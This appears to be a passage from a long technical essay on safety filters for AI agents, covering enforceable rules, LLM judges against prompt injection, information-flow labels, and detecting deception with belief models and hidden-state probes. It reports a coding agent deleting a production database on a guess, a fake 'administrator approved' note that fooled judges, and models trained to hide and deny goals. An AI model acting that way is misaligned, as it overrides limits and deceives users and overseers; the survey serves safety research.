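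If a filter with the four predicates from Baheri and Wei's file system had supervised this agent, it could not have told a folder with a junction to live files from an ordinary one, just as a camera-based filter cannot tell a full opaque bottle from an empty one. The test environment is not a protected directory, so both folders would have the same predicates. After 100,000 harmless deletions in ordinary folders, the certified risk of losing live files in the next deletion would be 0.6%, provided the engineer had listed that loss as a possible outcome. In the folder with the junction, the true risk is close to 100%.

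The margin added for imperfect predicates can't fix this. If two transcripts have the same predicates but one leads to certain harm and the other to none, η is 2, and the margin for a single call is already 100 percentage points. A fifth predicate, "this path leads through a link to another location", would solve the problem. Deleting through a link would become a separate case with no logged examples, so the filter would block it. A program can easily check whether a folder is a junction, but only after an engineer has thought to include that check.

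In other cases the missing fact isn't on the agent's computer. In April 2026, a coding agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production database at the hosting provider Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, users who deleted a database from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately and irreversibly.

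Railway recovered the data and changed the interface so that users can undo those deletions for 48 hours too. A certificate issued before the change would now overstate the risk. If a provider instead removed an undo period, an existing certificate would understate the risk, and nobody could tell from the agent's transcripts until a deletion turned out to be permanent.

The people who choose and update the predicates therefore remain responsible for them. Language models could propose candidates, but they are unreliable at turning ordinary language into formal descriptions. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

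## Which rules can a filter on actions enforce?

A filter can easily enforce "never delete the production database" because the forbidden call is itself the violation. Many other rules depend on more than the next action. A $100 transfer may break a spending limit only because of earlier transfers, and a payment breaks the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" only if the confirmation never comes. Whether an agent has leaked a secret can depend on what it would have written if the secret had been different.

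### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If P is the set of runs that obey the rule, this means:

if a run x is not in P, then for some n, no run with the same first n steps as x is in P.

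This definition goes back to Alpern and Schneider. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes the two conditions behind it, that a violation can be detected in finite time and that no later event can undo the violation.

"Nobody is denied the printer forever" isn't a safety property, because however long someone has waited, their turn could still come next. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a 61-second wait can't be undone. But a monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this rule either, since the clock keeps running after the program stops. Schneider notes that such a monitor could enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps.

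Tool calls are usually easier to handle than clocks or moving cars. Little changes while the agent is stopped, so the filter can wait to intervene until the call that would complete the violation.

### Storing the history

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule depends on the program's history, but only on whether it has read a file. If the monitor stores that fact, the rule becomes a constraint on the current state.

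The same approach works for amounts of money. Shawn Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* uses the example of an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

1. Never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
3. After the user revokes access, send nothing more.

The revocation rule needs one stored yes-or-no fact, and the spending cap needs a running total for each recipient and day. With a cap of $500, the margin function is $500 minus the day's highest total.

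| Proposed transfer | Recipient's total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to Ana | $200 | allow |
| $250 to Ana | $450 | allow |
| $100 to Ana | $550 | block |
| $100 to Ben | $100 | allow |
| $50 to Ana | $500 | allow |

The date has to come from a trusted clock, or the agent could advance the date whenever it reached the cap. The filter also has to cover every tool that can move money. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and a rule about sending works only if its author has found them all.

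Before using a long list of such rules, a company might want to check whether each one can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can check this for every possible rule if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. The check becomes possible if the counters only go up and the rules compare each one only with fixed limits. All totals above a counter's highest limit then have the same effect, so the program has only finitely many cases to examine.

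### A theorem about irreversible actions

Ray requires two things of a filter. It must be *sound*, so that no violation gets through whatever the agent proposes. It must also be *transparent*, so that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes obeys the rule. For any rule that at least one run obeys, the theorem states that a sound and transparent filter exists exactly when

- the rule is a safety property, and
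- a program can tell from the actions so far, and from any yes-or-no facts it receives, whether the agent has already broken the rule.

If both conditions hold, the filter is simple to build. It tracks the actions so far and blocks any action that would complete a violation.

The rule has to be a safety property. If it weren't, some run would break the rule even though each of its finite beginnings could still lead to a compliant run. If an agent proposed the actions of this run one by one, the actions up to and including each new one could also come from a compliant agent, so a transparent filter would have to allow it. The filter would then allow the whole run and so be unsound. Making random decisions or replacing actions instead of blocking them doesn't avoid this.

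Ray's counterexample is the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the filter allows a payment, the money is spent and the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have obtained the confirmation after paying.

A monitor could enforce the rule that every payment gets a confirmation by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. This works only if the payment can wait, and it fails when a shop sends its confirmation after receiving the money. A company could also require a manager's approval before each payment. That requirement is a safety property and may be sensible, but it doesn't ensure that a confirmation ever arrives.

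Most of this theory is older than language-model agents, and Ray doesn't claim the classical results as new. The theorem assumes that blocking an action has no effect of its own and that the filter's facts are correct, either of which can be false in practice.

### When the filter has to judge content

A filter can enforce the spending cap and the revocation rule with only records and arithmetic. To enforce the rule about emails, someone or something must decide whether a text contains personal data. Ray considers a judge, such as a language model, that gives each action a risk score, and a filter that blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. A low threshold blocks many harmless actions, and a high one misses many violations.

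In one of Ray's simulations, the scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and those of violations one with mean 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. These distributions imply the following trade-off:

| Violations missed | Threshold | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.17 | 43% |
| 0.25% | −0.31 | 62% |

If an agent attempts 20 violations in a row, a filter needs a miss rate of 0.25% to keep the risk that at least one gets through below 5%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same scores blocks fewer harmless actions at the same miss rate, so only better information can improve the trade-off.

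Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 the goals of prompt injections. Ray measured the chance that a judge scores a random injection goal above a random user request, which would be 50% for guessing. The judges ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models weren't consistently better.

When Ray used conformal calibration to limit missed violations to 5%, the filter blocked everything, whichever judge it used, because the dataset was too small. A 5% limit requires at least 19 attacks for calibration, and Ray used half of the dataset's 35. With a 10% limit, the filter based on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from 2024, missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary requests.

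The judges were given only the instructions, not their source. In another test, Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice, once as the user's request and once as an instruction found in untrusted tool output. The call was identical in both versions, so a judge given only the call could do no better than chance. When the source was included, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 56%.

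An attacker can also try to influence the judge. Ray added a short note to each of the 35 attacks, stating that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the note clearly raised the share of attacks missed by eight of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. It had no clear effect on the other three, including two Claude models from 2025. Such a note can't affect the spending cap, which depends only on amounts, recipients and dates.

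### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A judge's error rates on recorded actions don't determine how well a filter will work in use. Ray shows this with two imaginary agents that behave identically when no filter is present. After a blocked action, one stops, while the other may attempt a new violation. A company can't tell from any number of unfiltered runs which agent it has, so it has to test the agent with the filter on.

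Ray did this by running Qwen2.5-7B as the agent on 949 AgentDojo cases containing prompt injections, first without a filter and then with each of two judges.

| Filter | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The 3B judge stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded without a filter, it blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

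In a second round with 389 of the cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B judge's filter and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes these five as proof that blocking an action can lead an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but chance could also explain them, since the unfiltered agent's results on these cases also varied between rounds, from 45 successful attacks in the first to 38 in the second.

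Dantas and colleagues use the term *verifier tax* for the tasks lost when blocked agents turn to other unsafe routes, as in the earlier transaction experiment. They caution that this finding comes from a single study.

### Secrets and messages the agent didn't send

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague.

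A filter might catch that email by its wording, but a leak can be less obvious. Suppose the assistant writes only "Can we move our meeting?" and suggests 3 pm when the user has a clinic appointment and 4 pm when the user is seeing a dentist. Neither message mentions health, yet a colleague who knows the pattern can tell the two apart. Whether the message gives anything away depends on what the assistant would have written if the appointment had been different. If M(x, s) is the message for public information x and secret s, secrecy requires

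M(x, s) = M(x, s′) for every x and every pair of secrets s and s′.

Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. A filter has access only to the current run, so it can't check such a rule directly. Definitions of deception can also involve comparing runs.

Blocking can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If a filter blocked every run except those that output the secret bit, the remaining runs would together reveal the secret, even though each was acceptable before. With a safety property, removing runs never creates a violation.

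Analysts can still verify some secrecy rules before a program is used. If two runs are enough to show a violation, they can analyse two copies of the program side by side and treat "their messages match" as a safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method works with k copies when k runs are enough, for any number k. A filter could imitate the method by running an agent again with a made-up appointment in place of the real one. But this would test only one alternative, and a language model that picks words at random may write two different messages without leaking anything.

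### Replacing secrecy with labels

*Information-flow control* avoids the comparison by attaching labels to data, such as the set of people who may read it. In an example from *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the method to a command line for agents, A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read anything derived from both.

For an agent, the filter can keep a single set R of permitted readers for everything the agent has seen. When the agent reads new data that the people in A may see, the set becomes

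R′ = R ∩ A.

The filter blocks any message to a person outside R. This rule is a safety property, and R is the only history the filter has to store. *APPA* (2026) proves that, for labels of this kind, reading more can only shrink R or leave it unchanged.

Schneider observed that monitors described as preventing information flow enforce a stricter rule. After the calendar assistant reads the clinic appointment, R contains only the user. The filter then blocks "Can we move our meeting to 3 pm?" even if the assistant would have sent the same words without reading the appointment.

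Labels can also miss some leaks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that tracking labels during a run enforces *explicit secrecy*, which concerns information passed on in the data itself. Full secrecy would also cover what people can infer from an agent's choices. If the filter blocks emails only on days with a private appointment, a colleague could infer the appointment from the lack of email.

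### What the strictness costs

Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls and one of them, at a random position, reads something secret. If that call and every later one carry the secret label, then on average 10.5 of the 20 calls carry it. *Label creep* is the spread of labels to more and more of a system's work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

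Dividing the work among several agents helps, because an agent that never receives the secret can keep working freely. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model, using tasks of 20 tool calls. With more agents, a smaller share of calls carried the secret label, though the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents and letting agents communicate directly instead of through intermediaries also helped. With four sensitive calls and five agents, sending everything through a central agent added about five percentage points to the share of labelled calls. Even the ideal arrangement didn't stop labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to remove them.

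FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, keeps some secrets away from the agent. It stores a tool's result in a variable and gives the agent only the variable's name. The agent can forward a confidential report without reading it, so the agent's label doesn't change. Hiding the data isn't enough for a request such as "complete the tasks due today", where the agent has to know what the tasks are. A separate model without tools can read the data and return an answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no.

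On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when its policies were active. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1.

Removing a label requires a judgment about what is safe to release. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a checker decides whether the agent may pass on data after reading a sensitive record. Few leaks occurred in the tests, but the system again depends on a judgment that can be wrong, although only for data that someone wants to release.

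### Rules that conflict

Doshi and colleagues propose two rules for their calendar assistant. It must not email event details to anyone who isn't allowed to see them, and it must email every attendee after each change to an event. They group such rules by whether an action should be blocked, required, permitted without asking, or confirmed by the user.

A filter that can only block can't enforce the second rule completely. It can stop the assistant from doing anything else before sending the emails, but the assistant might then do nothing. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can keep the seller from turning to other business but can't make the seller deliver. To guarantee the emails, the filter would have to send them itself.

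The two rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a strict option, which is to block all emails after the assistant has listed the calendar's events. But the assistant has to list the events to find a clash, and if it then moves a meeting, it must notify the attendees but can't email them. Like the cup that holds 245 ml while the tap is running, the assistant is then in a state where no available action prevents a violation. The filter would have to block the change to the meeting or allow an exception, such as the pre-approved email templates that Doshi and colleagues suggest.

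Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their approach with a program that tries every run up to a fixed length. Without rules, the program quickly found leaks. With the rules in place, along with steps such as user confirmation, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings and notify people. They haven't yet tested a working agent, and they accept less autonomy and usefulness in exchange for guarantees. The filter also relies on correct labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues want the tools' providers to supply these labels, which is a risk when anyone can offer a tool.

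### Forbidding only the dangerous combination

A filter can use a less strict rule if the main concern is an attacker. To steal data through a prompt injection, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted text, have access to private data and be able to send something out. *Unsafe Only in Combination* (2026) describes a filter that assigns weights to dangerous combinations of capabilities and, when a tool call is unsafe, looks for the smallest change that would make it safe. Across three benchmarks, the filter reduced successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. In tasks where agents have to act on what they read, it also kept them more useful than filters based on information flow did.

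In its simplest form, such a rule requires the filter to record whether the agent has read untrusted text and whether it has read private data. The filter blocks outgoing messages only if the agent has read both. An agent that has read private data but no untrusted text can still send email, which the strict rule for the calendar assistant would forbid.

This freedom allows accidental leaks. A rule against the combination would have let the assistant's email through, because the user entered the clinic appointment and no attacker was involved.

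### How different harms fit

The table covers filters that can allow or block an agent's actions but can't act on their own.

| Harm | Can the filter prevent it? | What the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a protected file | Yes, as a constraint on the current state | a list of protected files |
| An email gives personal data to an unapproved recipient | Yes, as a constraint on the current state, except when the judge is wrong | an approved list and a judge of content |
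| One recipient gets more than $500 in a day | Yes, after adding history | a running total and a trusted clock |
| The agent sends something after the user revokes access | Yes, after adding history | one stored fact |
| An injected instruction makes the agent send out private data | Yes, after adding history, if the labels are correct | a record of whether it has read untrusted text and private data |
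| A secret influences the content of a message | Only through a stricter substitute | a set of permitted readers for everything the agent has read |
| A payment is never confirmed | No, unless it blocks all payments | the power to hold payments back |
| A customer waits more than an hour for a reply | No | the power to reply itself |

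## Can deception be written as a state to avoid?

A filter can stop an agent from sending an email, but whether the email deceives its reader depends on what the reader comes to believe and why the agent wrote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. To use this definition in a safety filter, a designer has to turn "belief" and "intentionally" into something a program can compute.

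### A definition a program can check

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. A speaker S deceives a listener T about a claim φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, although φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

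The test of intention also depends on what the agent would have done otherwise. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as intended if the agent would have found another action just as good had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were certain to arrive anyway, Bob would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

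Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and its opponent sees only whether it defends or retreats. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak army. In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only after a retreat.

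A weak army gets 2 points if it defends and 1 if it honestly retreats, because retreating leads the opponent to attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the army would prefer to retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, which means it intends the opponent's decision not to attack. The opponent acts as if the army were strong, and the army doesn't believe it is strong, so the bluff meets all three conditions.

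### A chatbot that sells laptops

Suppose a shop's chatbot sells a laptop whose battery lasts six hours in normal use. A designer could write deception as a state to avoid by including in the state the true battery life, the chatbot's belief about it, and the probability p that the buyer assigns to the claim "the battery lasts ten hours". A simple failure set contains every state in which this claim is false and p is above 0.9. When the claim is false, the margin is 0.9 − p.

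The filter also needs to predict how p will change. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) models a naive listener who assumes that any stated fact is true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and the buyer starts at 50%, the sentence "It lasts ten hours" raises p to 95% and lowers the margin from 0.4 to −0.05, so the filter blocks it. Silence is a safe fallback because it leaves p at 50%.

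This filter can also stop a belief that builds up gradually. Suppose the chatbot drops vague hints, and a buyer considers each one four times as likely if the battery lasts ten hours than if it doesn't. The first hint raises p from 50% to 80%, and a second would raise it to 94%. The filter allows the first and blocks the second, whereas checking each hint separately might allow both.

The table compares this constraint with a version that also requires the chatbot to believe the claim is false.

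| Case | Is it deception? | Buyer's belief only | Chatbot's belief added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data sheet wrongly gives ten hours, the chatbot repeats it, and the buyer is convinced | no, an honest mistake | flagged | allowed |
| The chatbot knows the truth and says ten hours, but the buyer has read reviews and doesn't believe it | no, but it is a lie | allowed | allowed |
| The chatbot says "It ran for ten hours in the manufacturer's test" to make a sale, without adding that the screen was dimmed | yes | flagged | flagged |
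| An advertisement has already convinced the buyer, and the chatbot talks only about the keyboard | no | flagged | flagged |

Philosophers call a true but misleading statement a *palter*. Tracking the buyer's belief helps here, because a filter that checked only whether sentences were true would allow the one about the manufacturer's test. But because the constraint depends on what the buyer believes, it misses a lie that the buyer doesn't believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive counts as deception only if it succeeds. A shop would presumably want to stop such lies too.

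In the last case, the conversation begins inside the failure set, so the safety value is negative before the chatbot has written anything. A switching filter would take over at once and make the chatbot correct the advertisement. The correction may be helpful, but the chatbot hasn't deceived anyone.

One remedy is to store the buyer's initial belief and limit the change. Abdulhai and colleagues do this with a measure called *belief misalignment*:

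(1/n) · ( ‖φ − b_n‖₁ − ‖φ − b_0‖₁ )

Here φ is the list of true facts, b_0 and b_n are the listener's beliefs before and after n statements, and the double bars add up the errors over all the facts. The chatbot that talks about the keyboard scores zero, and the lie that raises p from 50% to 95% scores 0.45.

If a filter used the formula as a limit, a chatbot could easily satisfy it dishonestly. The chatbot could offset a false claim about the battery with correct information about the weight, and nine harmless remarks after the lie would cut its score to a tenth of its original value. To prevent this, a designer would need to set a separate limit for each fact and drop the division by n.

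Even then, a limit on change misses some deception. Many philosophers think that keeping someone in a false belief they would otherwise have given up is also deception. If the buyer is about to open a review that gives six hours and the chatbot distracts them, p stays at 95%, so the measured change is zero. Whether the chatbot kept the buyer in error depends on what the buyer would have read without the distraction.

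### The same words with a different intention

Adding the chatbot's belief to the definition of the failure set keeps honest mistakes from counting as deception, but it doesn't account for intention. Suppose two chatbots know that a battery lasts six hours in normal use, and both write "It ran for ten hours in the manufacturer's test". One writes this to make a sale, and the other to answer a buyer who asked for the test result. In both cases, the buyer wrongly concludes that the battery lasts ten hours in normal use.

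Ward and colleagues' test distinguishes the two chatbots. If the buyer were certain to believe in ten hours whatever the chatbot wrote, the first chatbot could just as well write "six hours in normal use". The second would still give the test result, because the sentence about normal use doesn't answer the question. The facts, beliefs and words are the same in both conversations, so a filter whose state contains only these has to treat the chatbots alike.

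A designer could add the chatbot's goals to the state, but would then have to know them. An agent can also have several reasons for a choice, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Their full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that explains the choice. With ten possible outcomes, there are 1,023 sets to consider.

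Sahbane and colleagues enforce a rule that includes intention, but they check a whole policy instead of a single action. During training, their program compares each new policy with one already known to be safe, in every possible starting situation, and rejects the new policy if it would deceive the listener in any of them. In the war game, this led to the best honest policy.

It also prevented deception in a second game, in which the speaker earns points by telling the listener which of three numbers to bet on but can sometimes earn more by naming a wrong one. An alternative method, which removed the speaker's influence over the listener during training, prevented deception in both games too. But in the second game, the speaker could not learn anything under this method because it could earn points only by influencing the listener.

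Both games last a single step, the listener's policy is fixed, and the program is given every payoff. A shop has none of this information about its chatbot and customers. A runtime filter can't enforce a rule about intention directly, just as it can't enforce secrecy rules that compare several runs. It can only enforce a stricter or narrower rule instead.

### Treating beliefs as part of the state

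Control engineers have already built safety value functions that include beliefs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, consider a self-driving car that meets a person crossing the road. The car doesn't know whether the person is walking, at up to 2 metres per second, or riding a Segway, at up to 8. Its state combines the physical positions and speeds, x, with the probabilities it gives to the two types, b. Leaving out the part about reaching the destination, the equation is

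V(x, b) = min{ l(x), max over the car's actions of min over plausible human actions of V(x′, b′) }.

An action is plausible if it fits a type to which the car currently assigns at least 20% probability. In this calculation, the person may act ambiguously to keep the car uncertain of their type, and the car may act to force the person to reveal it. Hu and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulated crossings.

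| Planner | Failures | Average time | Failures with an unexpected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Drops unlikely types | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Always guards against both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Plans over its own future beliefs | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

Planning over beliefs made the car almost as fast as the most optimistic planner, and it caused no failures. In the last column, though, the person could act like a type the car had assigned a probability as low as 5%. This broke the assumption behind the proof, and the method sometimes failed.

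*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) allows for such errors by certifying the filter only where the car's inference is likely to be reliable. The certificate comes from simulated runs against an opponent that has learned to confuse the car. The method builds on a standard statistical test, in which 299 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of runs from the same source would fail.

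In both papers, the robot guards against being deceived, and the failure is still physical, such as a collision. The belief included in the state is the robot's own, which its software can read exactly. A filter that keeps a chatbot from deceiving people needs to track what the person the chatbot is talking to believes.

Bajcsy and Fisac include that person's internal state in their model, and their failure set can include psychological harm. Because the AI can't observe either directly, their filter avoids an *inferred* failure set, the situations in which the AI estimates that a failure may have occurred. In the shop example, their theorem would ensure that the chatbot never reaches a point where it estimates that it may have deceived the buyer. A chatbot that was bad at noticing misunderstandings could easily meet this condition.

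The guarantee is therefore only as good as the estimate of the listener's belief. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, show that such estimates can usefully constrain what a language model writes. They train one classifier to estimate whether each fact on a list is true and another to estimate whether the listener knows it. In a cooperative game, two players have to find a friend they have in common, and the model may use a fact φ only if

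P(φ is true) ≥ 1 − ε and P(the listener knows φ) ≥ 1 − ε.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the constraint raised the success rate from 75.0% to 82.5%. With random estimates the rate was 75.1%, so the improvement came from the content of the estimates. But the game supplied the list of facts. Li and colleagues also trained the classifiers on dialogues in which they knew each player's beliefs, and a shop has no such record of what its customers think.

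Abdulhai and colleagues use a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs. They tested the method on simulated conversations, including one in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. When 20 people rated 60 of the dialogues for deception, belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements. This supports tracking beliefs as well as the truth of each sentence. However, the listener was also a language model, so the study doesn't show how well the method would estimate a real buyer's beliefs.

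Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a penalty in training. In the house task, a small Llama model trained this way had a misalignment score of 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its task success score was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though they don't consider this a significant sacrifice.

### Reading what the speaker believes

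The chatbot's belief is easier to access than the buyer's because a program can read the model's hidden state. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and predicts, for example, whether the model is lying. Researchers usually report its *AUC*, the chance that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest statement, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements the model believes to be false. They used 163,016 transcripts, apparently the largest collection of its kind. Their definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading. They count a model as believing a claim if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model makes the claim when nothing pushes it to say otherwise,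 or if the model had to learn the claim to do well in training.

In the training transcripts, the falsehood is usually evident from the conversation. The probes face a harder test when only the model's belief determines whether a reply is deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They compared these false denials with true denials of goals the model didn't have. After each reply, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

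The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. On political topics about which Chinese models often make false statements, it was at least 98% for all but the smallest model. In tests with agents that secretly pursued a second task, the best probe reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that used only the agent's actions.

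But a much simpler method did equally well on the hidden goals. It compared the model's own probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" to the added question, and had a median AUC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

A probe can also fail when the model plays a different role, as happened with one of the eight models. That model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions say that the user is a business customer. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. With free users, it caught only 2% of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense "believe" its denial when it plays the free-user role.

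Other probes have failed to transfer in stranger ways. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that reached 96% to 99.9% on forms of deception missing from its training data. It also cites later tests in which probes averaged about 37%, worse than guessing. In one of these tests, the models had been through further training that never targeted the probe.

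Jayabahu offers an explanation for such a result other than the model hiding the truth. In a simple game, a model's instructions contain a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the expected answer, so a probe trained only on these conversations can't distinguish the two and may learn to detect the expected answer rather than the true bit.

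For a model that lied to rivals every time, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.6% on rival conversations, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 100% on the same hidden states. The hidden states therefore still encoded the truth, though the second probe may have found only a copy of the bit from the instructions. Like the probe trained only on ally conversations, a probe trained only on honest sales conversations might learn what a seller is expected to say about a battery.

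A probe can also learn the format of the training lies. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but warns that the probe may have recognised the template shared by all the lies. The test used only 12 facts per subject.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a universal lie detector is the right aim. Their best single probe improved the AUC by only 3.2 percentage points, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 10.8. They picked those probes using the test results, so to match that gain, a company would have to know in advance which type to expect. They also report that earlier probes raise false alarms on honest answers.

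### "Never assert what the probe marks as disbelieved"

A designer could forbid only statements that the probe identifies as knowing falsehoods, rather than all deception. The state is then the text so far and the model's hidden state, the margin is a threshold minus the probe's score, and the fallback is to withhold the statement. This rule is a safety property because any violation is visible in the statement itself.

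It also handles three of the four battery cases well, provided the probe is accurate. The filter allows the honest mistake, because the chatbot believes the data sheet. It blocks the lie even if the buyer wouldn't have believed it, and it lets the chatbot talk about the keyboard. It doesn't need to estimate the buyer's belief or the chatbot's intention.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a filter than for a monitor whose alarms a person reviews. At its best, the probe caught 94% of lies and flagged 2% of honest statements. If one statement in a hundred were a lie, a filter with those rates would block 94 lies and 198 honest statements out of every 10,000 statements, so about two thirds of its interventions would be mistakes. In a reply with 20 honest statements, it would have a 33% chance of blocking at least one if the errors were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues also say that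 false positives may be a challenge in real use. No threshold can separate a lie from an honest statement with the same hidden state, a limit that Mootz and colleagues proved for all latent filters.

Even a perfect probe would depend on what counts as belief. Suppose a chatbot learned from old reviews that the battery lasts six hours, and a new data sheet in the conversation lists ten. By Hollinsworth and colleagues' criteria, it could count as believing both, and the rule would then forbid it to assert either. The filter must also recognise when a sentence isn't an assertion, because a chatbot that writes a novel or makes an ironic remark produces sentences it doesn't believe without lying.

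The rule allows the remaining battery case, the true sentence about the manufacturer's test. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that true statements like this can help a speaker mislead. In another of their games, a keeper tries to send a burglar to the wrong container. The keeper builds its messages on statements it is confident are true and the burglar probably doesn't know. With GPT-4.1-nano as the keeper, this raised the share of burglars misled from 52.7% to 73.3%.

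## Can manipulation be written as a state to avoid?

A chatbot can steer people without saying anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person from boarding a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, which they describe by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a single definition because each is hard to pin down and measure. A safety filter adds a further difficulty, since a program would have to detect from the current state whether a feature is present.

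### Four marks of manipulation

An AI system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For example, a recommender system that chooses which posts or videos a person sees has an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable if its reward is clicks. This incentive exists at every moment of every run, so a failure set based on incentive would contain all states or none. A filter therefore can't use incentive to choose between two messages, although designers can use it to choose a training method.

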